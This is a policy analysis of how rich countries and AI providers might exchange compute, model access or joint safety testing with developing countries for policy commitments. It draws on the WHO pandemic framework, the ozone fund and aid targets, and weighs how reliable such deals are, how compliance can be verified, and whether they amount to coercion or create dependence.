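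Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO). A company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it couldn't afford. Other governments took notice of the refusal because scientists needed current samples to follow the virus's evolution and prepare vaccines. After four years of talks, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

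Countries agreed to send samples of influenza viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's laboratory network. A vaccine company that wants these samples must sign a contract with WHO and make at least two promises from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserving at least 10 per cent for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing its technology. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs, and most of this money helps countries prepare for a pandemic.

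The company contracts are binding, although the framework itself is not a treaty. By the late 2010s WHO estimated that the contracts covered more than 400 million doses of a future vaccine. The yearly payments have supported laboratories and disease surveillance, so countries have already received part of the benefit. No influenza pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promises, and in an emergency the government of a producing country might try to keep the first doses at home.

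The framework's contracts depend on companies requesting physical virus samples from WHO. A company can sometimes work from a virus's genetic sequence instead, because scientists publish these sequences online, and this weakens the countries' leverage.

Governments have since tried to extend the idea to other diseases. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left the exchange of pathogens and benefits to an annex. The agreement sets a target for companies to make 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as donations. Countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex.

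On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs from the July round, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts. They differ over where laboratories should keep samples and data, who may use them and on what terms, and when a company starts to owe something in return. More than 80 countries had already proposed standard contracts in December 2025. An alternative is to put minimum terms in the annex and let WHO negotiate with each company afterwards.

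Contracts were also the main demand of the developing countries' blocs when talks resumed in September, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). That round ended without consensus. *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that negotiators had still not decided whether to exclude influenza viruses. After the November round, governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

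James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that the exchange relies on the wrong leverage. He says companies can often get a pathogen from another source, and proving which sample or sequence a company used may be impractical. He would impose the duty when a company seeks permission to sell its product, because every government controls its own market.

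His argument applies even more strongly to AI. A new virus may circulate in only one country for weeks, but companies can often get language data elsewhere. Proving that a particular collection of text improved a finished model would also be very hard. A government could instead require a developer to test its model in local languages, with local testers, before public hospitals or schools buy it.

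The influenza framework is a closer model for joint testing than for compute. Local speakers and test prompts are like virus samples because they reveal a danger that others also want to know about. Companies could pay half the cost of a shared testing facility, as vaccine makers do for the laboratories. At the $500,000 per country assumed earlier for hosting two testers, $28 million a year would cover 56 countries. A central body could also sign the contracts, as WHO does.

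The comparison fails because a vaccine maker has no product without a virus sample or genetic sequence, whereas an AI company can sell a model it hasn't tested in Kiswahili. The source of the misuse risk also differs. In the influenza exchange, poorer countries send the dangerous item, the virus, to secure laboratories and get back a harmless vaccine. In an AI exchange, the provider would send the dangerous item, at least if it shared a model with its safeguards switched off.

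### Compute and testing compared with the four cases

| Good exchanged | Could the recipient misuse it? | Can others check the commitment? | What did or do recipients hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes, especially fuel technology | Mostly, though secret sites can escape inspectors | The option of building a bomb |
| Ozone grants | Hardly | Yes, from reported tonnes and air samples | Future use of the chemicals, mainly in China and India |
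| Help with customs | Hardly | Partly, from published rules and traders' complaints | Access to markets that exporters want |
| Pandemic vaccines and laboratory funds | Hardly | Yes, because laboratories know whether samples arrive | New virus samples |
| Compute | Yes, if the amount is large | A training limit on the provider's machines, yes; most safety promises, no | In some countries, smuggling routes or data-centre sites |
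| A place in joint testing | Little for languages, much for cyberattacks | Yes, because partners see the work | Speakers and knowledge of local dangers |

Providers found it easier to give benefits that recipients couldn't use against them. Rich countries argued about the size of the ozone fund, but they didn't have to consider whether a refrigerator factory would threaten their security. Wiaterek and Snoeij list AI's military uses among the reasons governments restrict its spread. Paying for regulators, customs officers and language tests would avoid most of this problem, and would resemble the ozone fund and the customs agreement more closely than a grant of chips would.

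In two of the cases, countries with strong leverage won terms that also helped weaker ones. China and India held out for an ozone fund that later supported 144 countries, and Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples led to a framework for all WHO members. Weaker countries did not get equal shares, as the ozone figures show, but they got far more than they could have won alone. India, Brazil and Indonesia could do the same in AI if they insisted on a common fund or testing facility. They would have to turn down private offers of chips while they waited, whereas China and India had to turn down far less while negotiating over ozone.

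All four cases come from negotiations that produced an agreement, so they make such bargains look more achievable than they are. Wiaterek and Snoeij give outer space as a less successful example. The UN called for its exploration to benefit all humankind, but developing countries still lag behind in using space technology for their economies. The UN's appeal had no equivalent of the ozone fund's budget or the influenza contracts, and neither do most of the AI offers made so far.

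## Whether each side could rely on the other

In most versions of the exchange, one side has to act first and trust the other to follow. A country could pass a law, buy cargo scanners and train inspectors, and the provider could then stop supplying compute. Or the provider could supply the compute and find that the country searches far fewer containers than it promised. Neither government can easily take the other to court for breaking the agreement.

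Users notice within minutes when a provider cuts off compute, but a recipient can break its promise quietly, for example by keeping a law in force while the customs office leaves half its posts empty. The recipient is also slower to retaliate, because a parliament may need a year to repeal a law, while a cloud company can close an account in an afternoon.

Each year, the hypothetical port country described earlier spends $1.5 million on compliance and receives compute worth $2.5 million, a gain of $1 million. If it must also spend $3 million at the start on scanners, software and training, it needs three years to recover that money. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule, the US government's earlier scheme of conditional access, lasted only four months before a new administration stopped enforcing it.

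If the compute comes through the cloud and the deal collapses after three months, the provider has supplied only about $625,000 worth. The country has spent nearly $3.4 million, so it is about $2.75 million worse off than if it had never signed. If the provider had instead shipped 114 chips at the start, worth about $3.4 million at the $30,000 each assumed earlier, the country would still have the chips, but it would also have them if it had never inspected a container. Cloud access is therefore the safest form of compute for the provider and the least reliable for the recipient, because the provider supplies little at a time and can stop whenever it likes.

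### The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI

On 23 September 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Together they promised more than $100 million to give developing countries access to models and computing credits, train their workers and expand local datasets.

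The U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI* (2024) lists the pledges by company. New pledges of compute or model access with a stated value came to only about $12 million: $10 million in cloud credits from Amazon, $1 million in credits from OpenAI and up to $1 million in access to Anthropic's models. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, Amazon's credits would buy 4 million GPU-hours for the whole developing world.

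The rest is hard to add up. Microsoft counted more than $12 billion of investment in data centres, internet connections and training, which is over a hundred times the headline figure and looks like ordinary business expansion. IBM extended an existing programme. The department put Nvidia's training at $10 million a year, while Nvidia described about $10 million of free training without saying whether this was annual. The announcement did not break down the $100 million or set delivery dates, so it would be difficult to prove that the partners had fallen short.

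The American government itself intended to provide $10 million, "subject to the availability of funds". A flyer from the U.S. Department of State invited expressions of interest by 31 January 2025, and Türkiye's higher education council, YÖK (2025), advertised the call on 17 January. In *Apply Now*, a post on a website about technology for development, Vota (2025) thought this first call probably concerned Anthropic's credits. Each project needed a leader with ties to a government. Applicants were supposed to uphold the UN's resolution on safe AI, but no government had to adopt a safety standard.

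Donald Trump returned to the presidency 11 days before the deadline. On his first day he signed the order *Reevaluating and Realigning United States Foreign Aid* (2025), which immediately paused new commitments and payments of development aid for 90 days. According to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a stop-work order then froze payments for projects already under way, and the administration later dissolved the US Agency for International Development and cancelled most foreign assistance awards.

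A year later, *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026) described the Partnership's status as unclear and called it "inoperational". There appears to be no public account of how much of the $100 million anyone received. Some credits may have reached users, because the order paused government money and the companies could still give away their own services.

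No recipient government had made a commitment in return, so the Partnership is evidence about aid pledges and only indirectly about bargains. A U.S. Department of State bulletin on the launch described making AI more inclusive as "not an act of generosity" but a matter of national interest, and of American companies' interests too. That reasoning did not protect the scheme from an administration that saw the national interest differently. A country that had passed a safety law in October 2024 to earn a share of the credits would probably have kept the law and received very little.

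### The aid target of 0.7 per cent

Rich countries' best-known promise to poorer ones has a much longer record. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to raise official aid to 0.7 per cent of national income by the middle of the decade. The resolution asked each country for its "best efforts", according to Development Initiatives' *0.7% aid target*. Most donors accepted the target at least as a long-term aim, but the United States never agreed to specific targets or timetables, according to the OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*.

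According to preliminary OECD figures (2026), only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7 per cent of gross national income in aid in 2025. The average was 0.26 per cent, for a total of $174.3 billion, whereas 0.7 per cent would have been about $470 billion. Total aid fell by 23.1 per cent that year, the largest annual drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9 per cent.

Britain went further than most countries by writing the 0.7 per cent aid target into law with the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015*, but it still gave less than that in 2025. When the target is missed, the Act's only penalty is that a minister must explain why to Parliament.

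Recipients have no obligations under the target, so they have nothing to withhold when donors miss it. A country that inspects cargo in return for compute is in a stronger position, because it can stop inspecting if the compute is not delivered. Reliability also depends on who provides the compute. On this record, Norway, which signed the September 2026 statement on frontier AI, would be a more dependable funder than the United States, although it has no frontier chips or models of its own.

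### What would make promises more reliable

A provider could put several years of funding in advance into a trust run by, for example, a regional development bank. The trustee would buy computing time each month as long as inspectors reported that the country was complying. If the country stopped complying, the trustee would return the remaining money to the provider. At the prices assumed earlier, the trust would need between $7 million and $12.5 million to buy a million GPU-hours a year for five years.

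A trust works only if the money leaves the provider's treasury. In May 2025 the White House asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion in approved but unspent funds, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift*. Legislators may dislike a trust because they would have to find five years' money at once and could not take it back for something more urgent. A trust also can't make a cloud company serve a country if the company's government forbids it.

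Multi-year contracts need less money at the start, and they can require a supplier to pay compensation if it leaves early. However, suppliers usually want a clause that excuses them if a government bans the service, which may be the event the recipient fears most. The provider also cannot move its chips to better-paying customers during the contract. If the contract has a fixed end date, each side has less to lose by cheating as that date approaches. The parties could extend a five-year contract by a year every year, so that at least four years always remained, but the provider would never be free of the obligation.

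Using several compute suppliers spreads the risk that one will stop. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) reports that many of the countries that depend heavily on aid rely on only a few donors, which makes them more vulnerable to shocks. Suppose each of two compute suppliers has a 20 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 4 per cent. If both suppliers are American, a single order from Washington could stop them together, so the chance of losing both may be close to 20 per cent. Adding a second supplier also reduces discounts and requires engineers who can keep the work running on two systems.

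Machines on the recipient's territory protect it from being cut off only if somebody local owns them, because a foreign cloud company can suspend an account even in a local data centre. Okolo favours investments like the one the US government's development finance corporation made in December 2024, when it bought a $90 million stake in the African company Cassava Technologies alongside Google and the Finnish investor Finnfund. An outside investor in such a company can sell its shares, but it can't easily switch off the machines. The provider therefore gives up much of its power to punish a breach, and the owner has to maintain the machines.

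Staged delivery reduces what either side can lose at once. The provider could cover the port country's $3 million start-up cost in three payments of $1 million, one after inspectors confirmed that parliament had passed the law, one after they confirmed that the scanners worked, and one after they confirmed that the officers had finished their training. The country would then have about $1 million at risk at any time. The provider would spend an extra $3 million, and the deal would need more inspections and start more slowly.

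The recipient must be able to reach its milestones. In November 2025 the State Department offered up to $150 million to expand deliveries of medical supplies by Zipline, an American drone company, if African governments signed contracts worth $400 million. Okolo doubts that heavily indebted governments can afford the contracts. Providers need milestones too. Microsoft's planned data centre in Kenya was supposed to open in May 2026, but in January Okolo cited a report that construction had not begun. Under a staged agreement, Kenya could have postponed its next step until construction started.

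Even honest partners will need somebody to settle disputes. If a monthly inspection wrongly reports a breach 5 per cent of the time, a country that complies perfectly has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in a year. An independent panel could rule within 60 days while the provider kept supplying compute. The provider could still suspend an account at once if someone was using it for an attack.

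The provider would have to give up the final say, which the US government seems reluctant to do, judging by its interruption of British model testing. The panel would also need a way to enforce its rulings, so it would work best with a trust that already held the money. A full tribunal could easily cost more than a grant of $2.5 million a year. A deal of that size would probably need only a trust, staged payments for the start-up costs, and one expert named in advance to settle disputes.

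### How a provider could check compliance

Inspections need to be quick as well as accurate. Suppose the port country's agreement has two years left, and the country would gain $2 million over that time by complying. If it stops inspecting cargo and the provider takes a year to notice, it receives $2.5 million in compute and spends nothing, so it gains more by cheating. If the provider notices after three months, the country gets only $625,000, much less than it would have gained by complying.

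**Adopting a standard.** Reading a law is much easier than finding out whether officials apply it. A 2024 U.S. Department of State grant notice, *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*, included an indicator that could hide the difference. It counted policies, laws and regulations "drafted, proposed, adopted, improved, or implemented" with American help, so a country could add one to the count with a draft that its parliament never passed.

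Inspectors could instead ask for the test records of products that the regulator has approved. If it has approved 100 and skipped the tests on 20 of them, a random sample of ten has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one untested product. The inspectors would be checking the regulator's work and could not promise that the products were safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. It would be unfair to cut off a country because a model it had tested properly later failed.

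**Reporting large data centres.** A provider can check a government's list against electricity records, chip sales and satellite images. Ansari notes that infrared sensors can detect heat from undeclared sites. Large sites are much harder to hide than small ones. Training the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which could go unnoticed in a university's electricity use. The 7,900 chips needed to reach California's frontier threshold in a year would draw about 10 megawatts, at the 1.3 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, and a power company would be likely to notice that.

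Locating a data centre does not show what it is used for. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often such monitoring raises a false alarm. Rich countries have not solved this problem either. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to verify them. A developing country could reasonably promise to report sites above a certain size and admit inspectors, but a provider should not ask it to guarantee what every customer does there.

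Ansari points out that export controls alone don't let anyone detect chips diverted through a third country. Inspectors can visit the declared buyer and check the serial numbers on its machines against the sales records. They should return unannounced, because the buyer could show them the chips once and ship them the next day.

The two governments could agree to test customs officers by sending disguised shipments through the port. If officers found 15 out of 20, the provider would have a rough estimate of how well they searched. This would be a better measure than the number of chips they seize, because a low number could mean either that there was little smuggling or that nobody looked. The provider would still need to watch neighbouring ports, and it should not blame the country if a clever smuggler got past a competent search.

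### The charge of coercion

The power to coerce weaker states looks like a danger to people who value self-determination, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a government pursuing its own strategic goals may regard it as an advantage. The charge that conditional access is coercion can be set out as an argument:

1. A country badly needs compute or models that only a few providers can supply.
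2. A provider will grant access only if the country changes its policy.
3. The country would not otherwise have chosen that policy.
4. Using a country's need to make it adopt such a policy is coercion.

The first premise is true of closed frontier models and export-controlled chips. It is much weaker for ordinary computing time, which many countries can rent, and for work that an open-weight model can do. The second premise is true of any bargaining good by definition.

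The third depends on what the provider asks for. A health ministry may already want to test hospital software and lack only the money. Malaysia, by contrast, seems to have tightened its controls on chip smuggling at least partly under pressure. Okolo lists those controls among the changes that governments made to avoid American economic and immigration restrictions.

The fourth premise is too broad. Most employees need their wages and would not do the same work for nothing, but few people would call every job coercive. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes the other person worse or better off than they would be in the normal course of events. By this test, a new grant of compute in return for cargo searches is an offer, even to a country that badly needs the compute.

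A defender of conditional access can also argue that a government may prefer a conditional offer to none. If other countries banned such offers to protect the port country from pressure, it would lose a deal worth $1 million a year, and the provider might keep its compute. Officials in poorer countries can also judge whether a deal is good for them.

Critics reply that consent means little without an alternative, which supports Schoemaker's complaint that poor states can only choose between patrons. This criticism is serious, but consent without an alternative is not always worthless. A patient with only one possible treatment can still agree to it, although her agreement would mean much less if her doctor had blocked her access to other treatments.

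The philosopher David Zimmerman made a similar point about wages in 1981, arguing that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively prevents the other person from reaching a situation they would strongly prefer. This matters for AI because a government that offers a country chips on conditions may also be the one stopping it from buying them. Such a government may have good security reasons for its export controls, but it can't present the offer as pure generosity.

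### The charge of dependence

A country that freely accepted the first offer can still become dependent as its ministries build services on one provider's systems and its engineers learn only those systems. Okolo and Raji (2026) connect this kind of dependence to gaps in education, infrastructure and access to decision-making, which reinforce one another. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* raises the related problem of governments building critical infrastructure on private systems they can't audit.

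This argument is persuasive for free use of finished models and for cloud credits that work with only one company. It is much less persuasive for joint testing, because testers can use their skills on another provider's products. Training local auditors, which Okolo also recommends, would help a country judge the systems it depends on. A government worried about dependence can therefore accept a conditional agreement but choose which benefits to take.

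### Compute for a country that excludes a rival's technology

Suppose an American provider offers the port country compute worth $2.5 million a year if it removes Chinese AI systems from its public services. This demand is plausible, since the State Department funded its 2024 grant from its Countering PRC Influence Fund, although the grant was meant for training and workshops. Many governments would rather keep both American and Chinese suppliers, and Okolo reports that Malaysia has expressed interest in working with both countries. The port country's position depends on what the provider has already done.

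| What the provider does | If the country refuses | Is it coercive? |
|---|---|---|
| Offers new compute and leaves the country free to buy elsewhere | Nothing changes | No, though it may be a bad deal |
| Blocks the country from buying chips, then offers compute on this condition | It still can't buy chips it could otherwise have had | Probably, unless the block has a separate security reason |
| Threatens to end a grant the country already relies on | It loses $2.5 million a year | Yes in effect, especially if the grant came without conditions |

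The reply that a country would prefer a conditional offer to none works well in the first case and badly in the other two. But an exclusion clause is a problem even in the first case, because it removes the alternative that made the country's consent meaningful. Suppose the Chinese provider would supply compute worth $1.5 million a year. Before signing, the country can turn down any American offer worth less than that. If it signs and removes the Chinese systems, restoring them might cost $4 million.

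When a four-year renewal comes up, the country could return to the Chinese provider and receive $6 million in compute over the term. Switching would cost $4 million, leaving a gain of $2 million, or $500,000 a year. The country would now accept any American offer worth more than that. The exclusion clause has therefore weakened its bargaining position by $1 million a year, which is the switching cost spread over four years. A promise to search cargo would not have had this effect.

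The provider may have a real security concern, but a condition narrower than full exclusion could usually address it. The country could agree to keep Chinese companies off the subsidised machines, or to remove any product that failed an independent security test, whatever country it came from. If the provider insists on full exclusion, the country should ask it to put the $4 million switching cost into a trust at the start, to be paid to the country if the provider leaves or worsens the terms. The country could then afford to refuse a bad renewal, and the provider would have to decide whether exclusion was worth the extra money.
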